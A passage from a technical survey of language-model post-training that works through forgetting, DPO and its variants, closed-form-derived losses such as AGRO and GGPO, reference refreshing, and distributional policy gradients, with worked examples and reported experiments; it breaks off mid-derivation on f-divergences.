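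### A quantitative account of forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain forgetting using a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. Let $w$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the old behaviour. Supervised training on only new examples drives $w$ to zero, even if the model can represent both behaviours perfectly. When the two distributions do not overlap, the loss contains the term $-\log(1-w)$, which is smallest at $w=0$.

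For reinforcement learning, they analyse the reverse KL to a target that gives the old behaviour a fixed share, and training converges to that share. If the model already represents the old behaviour correctly, the pull on it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the old and new behaviours. But this target includes the old behaviour by construction, as the target of a KL-penalized objective can, so the result does not explain why penalty-free training forgets little. They also analyse TTT-Discover, a method whose objective favours the highest rewards, and find that it can lose the old behaviour entirely if its KL penalty is too weak.

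In supervised training, replaying old examples as 20% of the data moves the optimum to $w=0.2$. With the reverse KL, replay doesn't move the optimum, but it ensures that finite batches include the old behaviour. Without replay, at $w=0.01$, 53% of batches of 64 on-policy samples would contain no example of the old behaviour, and updates from those batches would look like training on the new behaviour alone.

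## Direct preference optimization and other losses derived from the closed form

Policy-gradient methods approach the Gibbs target by sampling from the model and reinforcing responses that score well. Other methods use the target's formula to derive an equation that the target satisfies, then train the model to satisfy it too, much as in supervised learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with human comparisons, and later methods do it with numerical rewards. None of these methods has to compute $Z$, but they enforce the equation only on responses in the training data, which causes several of their failures.

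### From the Gibbs formula to the DPO loss

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to human comparisons, then trains the policy against it. The first stage usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

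In 2023 the paper that introduced DPO merged the two stages. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, set out the derivation step by step. Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we put this into the Bradley–Terry model:

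$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and maximizes the likelihood of the choices people made. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

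Researchers call $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the policy's *implicit reward*. If people compare a pair of responses many times, the loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted preference equals the observed frequency. The difference in implicit reward then equals the difference in true reward, so the policy passes the log-odds test on that pair. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, people prefer the third response to the first 88.1% of the time, and DPO matches this frequency when the policy's log odds of the third response over the first are 2 higher than the reference's.

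With unlimited data, exactly minimizing the loss yields the Gibbs target under three conditions. The preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons must link every pair of responses directly or through a chain, and the policy class must contain the target.

### Responses that the data leave out

Suppose the data for the three-response example compare only the second and third responses. DPO then determines the odds between those two but does not constrain the probability of the first. The policies (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), (0.5, 0.178, 0.322) and (0.9, 0.036, 0.064) all have the lowest possible loss. The first is the Gibbs target, the second has an optimality gap of 0.266, and the third has a gap of 1.243 and scores worse than the untrained reference.

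Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the problem remains even if the implicit reward matches the true reward, including the constant, up to a small average error on responses from the reference policy. This assumes more than DPO can deliver. In their example, the reference gives one of three responses zero probability. If the implicit rewards of the other two are both slightly too low, the leftover probability goes to the third. At $\beta=0.1$, if both are too low by 0.01, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference never gives that response, the KL penalty is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

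A language model gives every response some probability, so the KL penalty stays finite, but the bounds are still of little use. Song and colleagues show that DPO's gap is at most of order $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward and $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy in the class to its probability under the reference. If the reference gives a long response a probability of $10^{-100}$ and some policy in the class always produces it, $C$ is at least $10^{100}$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) informally reach a similar conclusion in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, that DPO needs unlimited data covering the whole space of prompts and responses to converge to the target.

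Two-stage training needs coverage of fewer policies. If the learned reward stays between $-R$ and $R$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference, so coverage is needed only for policies within that distance. Developers commonly bound the learned reward by clipping or normalizing it. The guarantee can still be weak because, as Song and colleagues note, a policy with a moderate KL divergence can give some responses exponentially more probability than the reference does.

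Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the policy. They trained two Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from the reference from 69 to 49 nats. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats. The penalty compensates for missing data. With complete data, the optimum of the DPO term alone is already the Gibbs target, and adding the penalty moves the optimum back towards the reference.

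### When the policy class lacks the target

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can lower expected reward even with full coverage, unlimited data and exact minimization. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The trained policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the first response more likely relative to the third only by making the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

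If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair. People prefer the first, whose reward is higher by 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta=1$. Gopalan and colleagues analyse large $\beta$, but the effect is easy to see at $\beta=1$. The table gives DPO's exact solution for different comparison data, alongside the best policy in the class and the best unrestricted policy.

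| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities | Expected reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, first against third | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.579 |
| DPO, first against second | −0.5 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 1.199 | 1.121 |
| DPO, second against third | −2 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 1.750 | 1.092 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.426 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.167 | 1.109 |
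| Best in the class | −0.995 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.418 | 1.154 |
| Gibbs target | none | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.575 | 1.309 |

If the class contained the target, every choice of pairs that linked the responses would give the same policy. Here it doesn't, so the choice of pairs determines whether training helps or harms. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would find the best policy in the class from any of these datasets that links the responses. At its optimum, it also can't reduce expected reward below the reference's, because the reference has no KL penalty and any policy that beats it on the penalized objective must have at least as much reward.

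Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the best policy in the class when $\beta$ is large. In the example, adding 1.5 to the first and second responses accounts for the part of the reward that the policy can't express and leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so AuxDPO sets $\theta=-0.5/\beta$ whichever pairs dominate the data. This is correct to first order when $\beta$ is large, but at $\beta=1$ it is only about half of the best value.

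Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. These results are consistent with the theory, but they do not show how much of DPO's deficit comes from the policy class, since a small accuracy gain could have other causes.

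The counterexample assumes a reward model that can represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and compares the best policies that two-stage training and DPO can produce with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class lacks the target, two-stage training is at least as good as DPO. If the policy class contains the target but the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good. When both are limited, either method can produce the better policy.

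In one of their cases, the reward model can express exactly the same functions as DPO's implicit reward, and the two approaches produce equally good policies. A two-stage pipeline whose reward model could express only rewards of the form $(t,-t,0)$ would fail on Gopalan and colleagues' example just as DPO does. So two-stage training does better on that example because its reward model is more expressive than its policy.

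Shi and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation in language models. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy's probability for each token must also reflect the soft value of every continuation. They construct a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity to reach a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ from $n$ comparisons. In DPO, the probability of the first token must also reflect what the reference model may generate next, which involves all the features, and the error is of order $d/n$ even though the policy class contains the target.

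Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened instead. Both results fit the theory, but freezing layers also makes optimization harder, so the experiments can't establish whether the policy class lacked a better policy or training failed to find it.

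### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Under the Bradley–Terry model, finite rewards never make a preference certain, but the labels for a pair often all favour the same response. The DPO loss for that pair then keeps falling as the log ratio between the two responses grows, and it has no minimum. This always happens when each pair has a single label and the policy can fit every pair separately. A response that people would prefer 73% of the time then looks like one they prefer 100% of the time. $\beta$ still affects how fast the loss flattens, but no longer determines a finite distance from the reference. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which implicit rewards tend to infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability.

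Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to give the log ratio a finite goal. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With a single label and $\beta=0.1$, this loss is lowest when the log odds between the two responses have moved 5 nats from the reference, and it rises if they move further. The policy therefore stays a finite distance from the reference even when everyone prefers the same response.

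IPO's optimum is also a Gibbs distribution, but for a different reward. When preferences vary, the squared loss averages over them, and the reward becomes the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. In the three-response example, with both responses in each pair drawn from the reference, these probabilities are 0.354, 0.569 and 0.760. The optimum at $\beta=1$ is (0.427, 0.317, 0.256), compared with DPO's (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). A policy trained with IPO should therefore fail a test based on the Bradley–Terry reward even if training succeeded completely. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, too, can have an infinite penalty when the reference doesn't cover every response.

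### Preferred responses that lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues studied this effect in 2024 and called it *likelihood displacement*. Gopalan and colleagues describe the result as showing that a gradient step on the DPO loss can make the preferred response less likely than it was under the starting model.

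This alone does not show that training has missed the target. The Gibbs target raises a response's probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.027 in the three-response example. The second response has a reward of 1, so its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.292 at the target, even though people prefer it to the first response 73% of the time. Both responses in that pair lose probability because the third has a higher reward.

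Whether a drop in the preferred response's probability is a problem depends on which responses gain probability. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, the third of which is missing from the data. The features of the middle response are the average of the other two. If people prefer the middle response to the first with a reward difference of 1, a policy that is linear in these features puts the third response another 1 above the middle. Starting from a uniform reference at $\beta=1$, DPO gives the first, middle and third responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The preferred middle response has fallen from 0.333, which is correct if the third response's reward really is 2 higher than the first's. If the third response is harmful, the data contain nothing to correct the error.

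Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, claiming that DPO and two-stage training are equivalent if and only if, for every pair in the data, the Gibbs target gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. This requires the reference's log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to be above $-(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta$, so a reference that favours the rejected response strongly enough violates it.

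The condition can fail. In the three-response example at $\beta=3$, the Gibbs target is (0.382, 0.320, 0.298), so the worst response remains the most likely. But the substitution that produces the DPO loss is still valid, because it uses the change in log odds from the reference, not the sign of the log odds. With Bradley–Terry preferences and full coverage, DPO and two-stage training at $\beta=3$ both have exactly this target as their optimum. The "only if" half of the claim is therefore wrong for the ideal case. DPO and two-stage training do differ when every label for a pair agrees, but that is the near-certainty problem, which also occurs with good references.

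Their paper also describes an "undesirable solution space", in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one relative to the reference, but still gives the preferred response lower probability. When their condition fails, the Gibbs target lies in this space. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this target is the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. Their alternative, constrained preference optimization, adds a constraint that excludes the space, and so has a different optimum. They also say that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to leave the space. The gradient's weight is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in log odds from the reference, so it starts at one half. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference that favours the rejected response by 20 nats, the weight is still 0.12 when the policy gives the two responses equal probability,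 so this factor slows training but does not stop it by itself.

### What online sampling repairs

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy, has people or a reward model compare them, and continues training. This corrects responses that have become too common, but not ones that have nearly disappeared. Suppose DPO on comparisons of the second and third responses has let the first response's probability rise to 0.9. Almost every new pair will then contain the first response, and the new comparisons will push its probability back down towards 0.179. If its probability has instead fallen to one in a million, new pairs will almost never include it, and the policy will stay 0.197 short of the optimum.

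Xiong and colleagues therefore use two policies to generate each pair. The first is the best policy given the data so far. They choose the second to make comparisons with the first informative about uncertain rewards, within a limit on its distance from the first. If the existing data already have good coverage, the reference model can serve as the second policy. They keep the original model as the reference in every round, so the target stays the same while the data improve. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a win rate of 34.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and outperformed ordinary DPO.

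Online data can also change the direction of training. Shi and colleagues analyse PILAF, a sampler that mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from two altered versions of it, one moved further from the reference and one moved closer to it. With this sampler, the gradient of the online DPO loss is approximately proportional to the gradient of the penalized objective for each prompt. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the mismatch between implicit and true rewards. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large are consistent with this. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, online DPO fell further behind two-stage training at larger scales.

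If a policy class does not contain the target policy, collecting new data does not add it. Shi and colleagues prove that on some problems online DPO, even with PILAF, ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, while two-stage training finds the best available policy. However, if the reward model has the same limits as the policy, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and two-stage training, because it can concentrate its limited accuracy on the responses that the current policy produces.

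### Losses that make the adjusted reward constant

When a numerical reward is available, the loss doesn't need a preference model. The adjusted reward $R_\pi$ is constant when the policy equals the Gibbs target, so a loss can penalize its variation directly. The samples can come from any policy that covers the responses, including an old copy of the model, without reweighting by probability ratios.

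Nachum and colleagues introduced an early version, path consistency learning, in 2017. It learns the policy and the soft values together by minimizing the squared error in the token-level identity that links them. For a whole response the loss reduces to $(R_\pi(y)-v)^2$, where $v$ should end up equal to $\beta\log Z$. According to Zhang and Zhang, the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 used a squared regression of this kind and updated the reference between iterations.

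These regressions need a value of $v$ close to $\beta\log Z$. The mean reward of responses sampled from the reference is lower than this unless all the rewards are equal. In the three-response example, the mean is 0.7 and $\beta\log Z$ is 1.027. With $v = 0.7$, no policy makes the loss zero, and the minimizer is about (0.225, 0.322, 0.453), whose objective value is 0.013 below the optimum. The gap between the mean reward and $\beta\log Z$ is small when $\beta$ is large and grows as $\beta$ falls.

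AGRO, by Tang and colleagues, avoids the choice of $v$ by minimizing half the variance of the adjusted reward among responses to the same prompt. This is equivalent to using the best $v$ for the current policy at every step. It also amounts to squaring the error in the log-odds equation for pairs of responses, because the variance is half the average squared difference between two independent samples. If the samples cover every response and the policy class contains the target, the target is the only minimizer. On samples from the current policy, the gradient of AGRO's loss is $-\beta$ times the exact policy gradient, so AGRO moves the weights in the same direction as policy gradient ascent. The two methods differ when the samples come from another distribution.

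### A loss equal to the optimality gap

Zhang and Zhang's Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO) measures variation with an exponential instead of a square. If $\mu$ is the policy that generated the samples, the loss is

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[e^{R_\pi(y)/\beta}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R_\pi(y)\right]$$

This loss is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, and it is zero only if the adjusted reward is constant over the samples. When $\mu$ is the current policy, $\pi(y)e^{R_\pi(y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the first average is $Z$. The second average is the penalized objective $J(\pi)$, so the loss equals the optimality gap, $\beta\log Z-J(\pi)$.

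At the reference policy in the three-response example, GGPO's loss is 0.327, which is the gap given in the example's first table. AGRO's loss divided by $\beta$ is 0.305. This scaled loss approximates the gap when adjusted rewards vary little compared with $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the approximation is poor, since the gap is 1.139 and AGRO's scaled loss is 3.05.

This would directly measure whether the model has reached the optimum if we could compute the averages exactly. Real training uses small groups, and the logarithm of a small sample's average is, in expectation, lower than the logarithm of the true average. With groups of two responses, the expected loss at the reference is 0.137 instead of 0.327. Larger groups come closer, but a group of practical size almost never contains a response with a probability of one in a million. The group loss can therefore be zero in nearly every batch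 even when the true gap is not zero.

The on-policy loss equals $\beta$ times the reverse KL to the target, but its gradient with the samples held fixed is $\beta$ times the gradient of the forward KL, which distributional policy gradients minimize. In principle this removes the factor $\pi(y)$ that makes policy gradients slow to recover lost responses. If the first response's probability has fallen to one in a million, the exact forward-KL gradient pushes its parameter up with a strength of about 0.179. But with groups of eight samples, the response appears in about eight of every million groups, and its coefficient can't exceed 7/8. The expected push is then at most 0.000007, so finite sampling removes nearly all of the advantage.

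Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, $\beta=0.01$ and groups of eight. After 8,000 updates, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 46.6% for GGPO, 45.1% for AGRO and 42.6% for GRPO. GGPO's advantage was larger with outdated samples. When they made 128 updates on each set of responses before generating more, GGPO scored 46.4%, AGRO 40.9% and GRPO 39.0%.

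When trained on a fixed pool of responses, GGPO reached 59.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, after 240 updates. By 400 updates it had fallen to 48.3%, as the policy moved further from the one that generated the pool. AGRO also rose and then fell. Neither method had repeated a response, so the decline did not come from memorizing a few examples over many passes. A more likely cause is that the loss constrains only responses in the pool, which became less representative of what the model would write.

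### Refreshing the reference

GGPO's 46.6% result depends on replacing the reference with the current model every 160 updates. GGPO scored much lower when it kept the original reference throughout. All the figures below are average accuracy on the five benchmarks at $\beta=0.01$. The figure for each method's default setting is a mean of three runs, and every other figure comes from a single run.

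| Method | Fixed reference | Refresh every 320 updates | Refresh every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64 (default) | 42.48 | 42.40 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 43.86 | 45.07 (default) |
| GGPO | 32.96 | 44.96 | 46.58 (default) |

In theory, refreshing the reference policy weakens the penalty. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the policy by the same exponential of the reward, so $T$ rounds at $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/T$. The default run had 50 rounds, which would correspond to one round at $\beta=0.0002$.

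This can't explain the ablation, because at $\beta=0.01$ one exact round, which reaches the fixed-reference target, already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. A model at that target would solve practically every training problem that the reference ever solves, so further rounds could add almost nothing. If GGPO had reached either target, the accuracy on training problems would have been the same.

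Zhang and Zhang's diagnostics show that the runs were far from their targets. In the last 800 updates with a fixed reference, the average log ratio of policy to reference on GGPO's training responses was 6.0 nats. At the target, a wrong answer would have a log ratio 100 nats below that of a correct answer to the same problem. Every training group contained at least one wrong answer out of eight, which lowers the average by at least 12.5 nats. An average of 6.0 would therefore require problems that the reference solves only about once in a hundred million tries. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss late in training was also close to that of a policy identical to its reference. It averaged 0.619 with a fixed reference and 0.531 with refreshing, while an identical policy would have a loss of 0.611 on a group with two correct answers and 0.527 on a group with three.

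The experiment compares two ways of falling short of the optimum. The most likely reason the fixed reference made training worse is how GGPO treats correct answers. Among answers with equal reward, it gives each a weight proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, which favours those whose probability has risen least relative to the reference. Lowering $\beta$ does not weaken this effect. In a group with four correct answers out of eight, and with $\beta$ close to zero, training lowers a correct answer's probability once its log ratio, $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, is more than 0.85 nats above a suitable average of the other three. Log ratios add up over hundreds of tokens, so differences of this size arise easily. They accumulate with a fixed reference, whereas refreshing the reference resets them to zero.

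This pressure preserves the reference's proportions among correct answers, as the Gibbs target requires. A moderate amount of it also seems to help. When Zhang and Zhang removed the log ratio from the weights but kept everything else, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.1%. They caution that their diagnostics do not isolate how much the reweighting contributes. Refreshing the reference had almost no effect on GRPO, which uses it only in a weak separate penalty.

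Their theory covers inexact rounds, but only under conditions far from those of these runs. The guarantee for the final policy requires $\beta$ to be at least $2H+1$, where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens. For responses of 1,000 tokens, $\beta$ would have to be at least 2,001, and taking a problem from 1% to 90% accuracy would need about 13,600 exact rounds. With $\beta$ that large, refreshing amounts to mirror ascent with tiny steps. At $\beta=0.01$, the target of each round is far from where the round starts, and the round stops long before reaching it.

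The ablation is therefore evidence that training toward a distant fixed target can work poorly, but it doesn't show that the target itself is a bad policy. This gives a developer who only wants accuracy a good reason to refresh the reference. Xiong and colleagues point out that using the previous round's policy as the reference in effect optimizes the reward without regularization. Someone who wants a particular posterior, with the original model as the prior, then loses the fixed reference that training could use to correct its mistakes.

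As in staged training, an error in one round carries over to the next. In the three-response example, suppose that a first round at $\beta=1$ wrongly reduces the first response's probability to one in a million and keeps the other two responses in the target's proportions. An exact second round with a refreshed reference gives the first response a probability of about 0.0000002. Exact training against the original reference at $\beta=0.5$, which would be equivalent if both rounds were exact, would restore it to 0.037.

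In the language-model runs, policy entropy late in training was lower when the reference was refreshed every 160 updates than when it stayed fixed (0.19 versus 0.35 for GGPO, and 0.07 versus 0.19 for AGRO). The refreshed GGPO model still solved more of the benchmark problems at least once in 32 tries than the base model did (73.9% versus 62.7%). Neither measure shows whether correct solutions kept the relative probabilities they had under the original reference.

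## Distributional policy gradients

Distributional policy gradients fit the policy directly to the target distribution, whereas the losses derived from the closed form make it satisfy an equation. Developers write the target's formula without its normalizing constant, then train the model to minimize the forward KL, which penalizes giving too little probability to the target's responses much more heavily than the reverse KL does. But they have to estimate the gradient from samples, and the responses that matter most to the estimate are often the rarest in those samples.

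### Generative distributional control

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from requirements on a model's output as a whole. A requirement can apply to every text (each one must contain the word "amazing") or only to an average (half of all biographies must be about women). Among the distributions that meet the requirements, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. If $\phi_i(y)$ measures property $i$ of text $y$, this distribution is proportional to

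$$P(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big)$$

To find the $\lambda_i$, they draw texts from the pretrained model, weight each one by the exponential, and adjust the $\lambda_i$ until the weighted averages match the requirements. If every text must have the property, the target is the filtered model, and $P(y)$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for texts that have it and zero for the rest.

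When the requirement is on an average, the target is a Gibbs target whose strength $\lambda$ depends on the required value. Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 model that wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies. Raising this to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so $\lambda$ is 2.53. KL-penalized training has the same target if the reward is 1 for a biography of a woman and $\beta=0.40$. A reward for single texts can therefore express a requirement on an average when it is combined with a KL penalty of the right strength. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that such a reward cannot express this requirement, which is true of plain reward maximization because it would push the share to 100%.

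### The gradient and the algorithm

Let $p=P/Z$ be the normalized target. The gradient of the forward KL is minus the target's average of $\nabla\log\pi$, the direction that makes a response more likely. Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the method samples from a *proposal* $q$, which must cover every response that the target produces, and corrects for the difference with weights:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

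Since $Z$ only rescales the step, training can begin without it. The algorithm comes from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, which replaces the proposal when the policy gives a set of held-out texts a higher likelihood. Khalifa and colleagues had no such texts, so their version compares KL divergences instead:

1. Set both the policy and the proposal to the pretrained model.
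2. Draw a batch from the proposal, and for each sample move the policy's parameters along $\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)$.
3. Average the weights $P(y)/q(y)$ over the batch. This is an unbiased estimate of $Z$ for any proposal that covers the target, so it can go into a running mean over all batches.
4. Estimate the forward KL from the target to the policy as $-\log Z+\frac1Z\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\log\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$, and do the same for the proposal.
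5. If the policy is closer to the target than the proposal is, make it the new proposal. Return to step 2.

In the three-response example, with the reference as proposal, the weights are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and their mean is $Z=2.793$. Step 5 prevents a switch to a proposal that almost never produces some of the target's responses. If the policy had cut the first response's probability to one in a million, samples from the reference would still include that response half the time. The forward KL estimated from those samples would be 2.0 for the policy and 0.323 for the reference, so the reference would remain the proposal.

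Khalifa and colleagues tested the replacement rule on the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appear in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, respectively. Training converged much faster with the rule than with a fixed proposal, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

They also trained GPT-2 on 17 requirements that applied to every text, and in their samples the distributional method avoids collapsing onto a few texts. When the requirement was that a classifier rate each text as very positive, two sentences made up 80% of the 10,000 samples from PPO with a KL penalty. A model trained to maximize $P(y)$ as a reward produced the same sentence all 10,000 times, because a single text has the highest $P(y)$. The texts they list from the distributional method each occurred once.

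However, the method did not reach its targets. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36% instead of 50%, and the share about science reached only about 20% instead of 40%. Part of the shortfall could come from the fit of $\lambda$, which stops once the squared error is below 0.01. But this allows an error of at most 10 percentage points, so the policies fell short even after accounting for it.

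To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary supervised training. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. When the loss on held-out texts was lowest, only 56% of the texts the model generated contained the word. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a hint that such models struggle to satisfy the requirement strictly. But the model was trained on only about 4,100 texts, so a lack of data could also explain the result. The forward KL also penalizes this kind of failure lightly. Putting 44% of the probability on unacceptable texts adds only $-\log 0.56=0.58$ nats for a whole text, and many small errors in wording could add up to more.

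### Comparison with the KL-penalized policy gradient

If the proposal is the current policy, each sample has weight $P(y)/\pi(y)$. For a Gibbs target, this equals $e^{R_\pi(y)/\beta}$, where $R_\pi$ is the adjusted reward. The two methods therefore use the same information about each sample. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues compare them in a similar way.

| | KL-penalized policy gradient | Distributional policy gradient |
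|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the target | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| Weight on a sample's $\nabla\log\pi$ | $R_\pi(y)$ | $e^{R_\pi(y)/\beta}$ |
| Baseline | Mean of $R_\pi$, changes with the policy | $Z$, fixed |
| Weight at the target | $\beta\log Z$ for every response | $Z$ for every response |

Both weights depend on the current policy, but the reference and the reward fix the target before training starts. The distributional weight has the same average, $\sum_y P(y)=Z$, under any policy that covers the target, so training cannot maximize it as it would a reward. An implementation must treat the weight as a constant when it differentiates, because the gradient of the weight would otherwise cancel the rest of the gradient on average.

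A baseline helps both methods for the same reason. When the model matches the target in the three-response example, every sample has a weight of 2.793, so each update raises the probability of the sampled responses, and these changes cancel out only over many batches. Subtracting $Z$ from the weight makes the update zero for every sample. When the target is the filtered model, subtracting $Z$ also gives a negative weight to rejected samples, which contribute nothing without a baseline. $Z$ never changes, so its estimate can use every batch since training began, while the mean adjusted reward must be estimated again after each update.

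The baseline also helps measure how far the policy is from the target. The average absolute difference between weight and baseline, divided by $Z$, is twice the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the policy into the target. In the example, this distance is 0.329 at the reference policy. Like the adjusted-reward test, however, this measure cannot detect when the policy never gives a response that the target includes. Samples from the policy that never gives the first response would produce estimates of 2.293 for $Z$ and zero for the distance.

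Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues compared the methods on ten tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Six tasks imposed a requirement on every text, two imposed requirements on averages across texts, and two combined both kinds. On the first six, plain policy gradient soon satisfied the requirement in most texts but moved far from GPT-2 and lost diversity. PPO with a KL penalty stayed closer to GPT-2, but it still lost diversity and its training was unstable. The distributional method kept its texts varied. Adding the baseline brought the policy closer to the target and slightly raised the share of texts that met the requirement. The baseline mattered most with small batches. With 256 samples per batch, the model needed a million samples before half its texts contained "amazing", and without the baseline it never reached half. With 2,048 samples per batch, the model needed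 four million.

### Rare samples with very large weights

A baseline cannot remove the main source of variance. Suppose again that the policy gives the first response a probability of one in a million and keeps the others in the target's proportions. If the policy is also the proposal, the first response has a weight of 500,000 and every other response has a weight of 2.293. The first response appears in about one in every 3,900 batches of 256 samples, and a batch that contains it gives an estimate of $Z$ of nearly 2,000. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but almost no single batch gives a value close to that average.

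Keeping the reference as the proposal solves this problem, but when acceptable texts are rare, most batches may contain none. At the start of training on "Vampire", this would be true of 97.5% of batches of 256 texts. A good proposal has to produce acceptable texts often and cover every kind of text that the target produces. For hard tasks, it may be that neither the reference nor the trained policy does both. Larger batches reduce the variance but require more compute. The remaining option is to change the weights by choosing a different divergence.

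### Other divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalize the method to the family of f-divergences. Each member has a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and when the target gives every response some probability, the divergence is the target's average of $f(\pi/p)$. They prove that its gradient is

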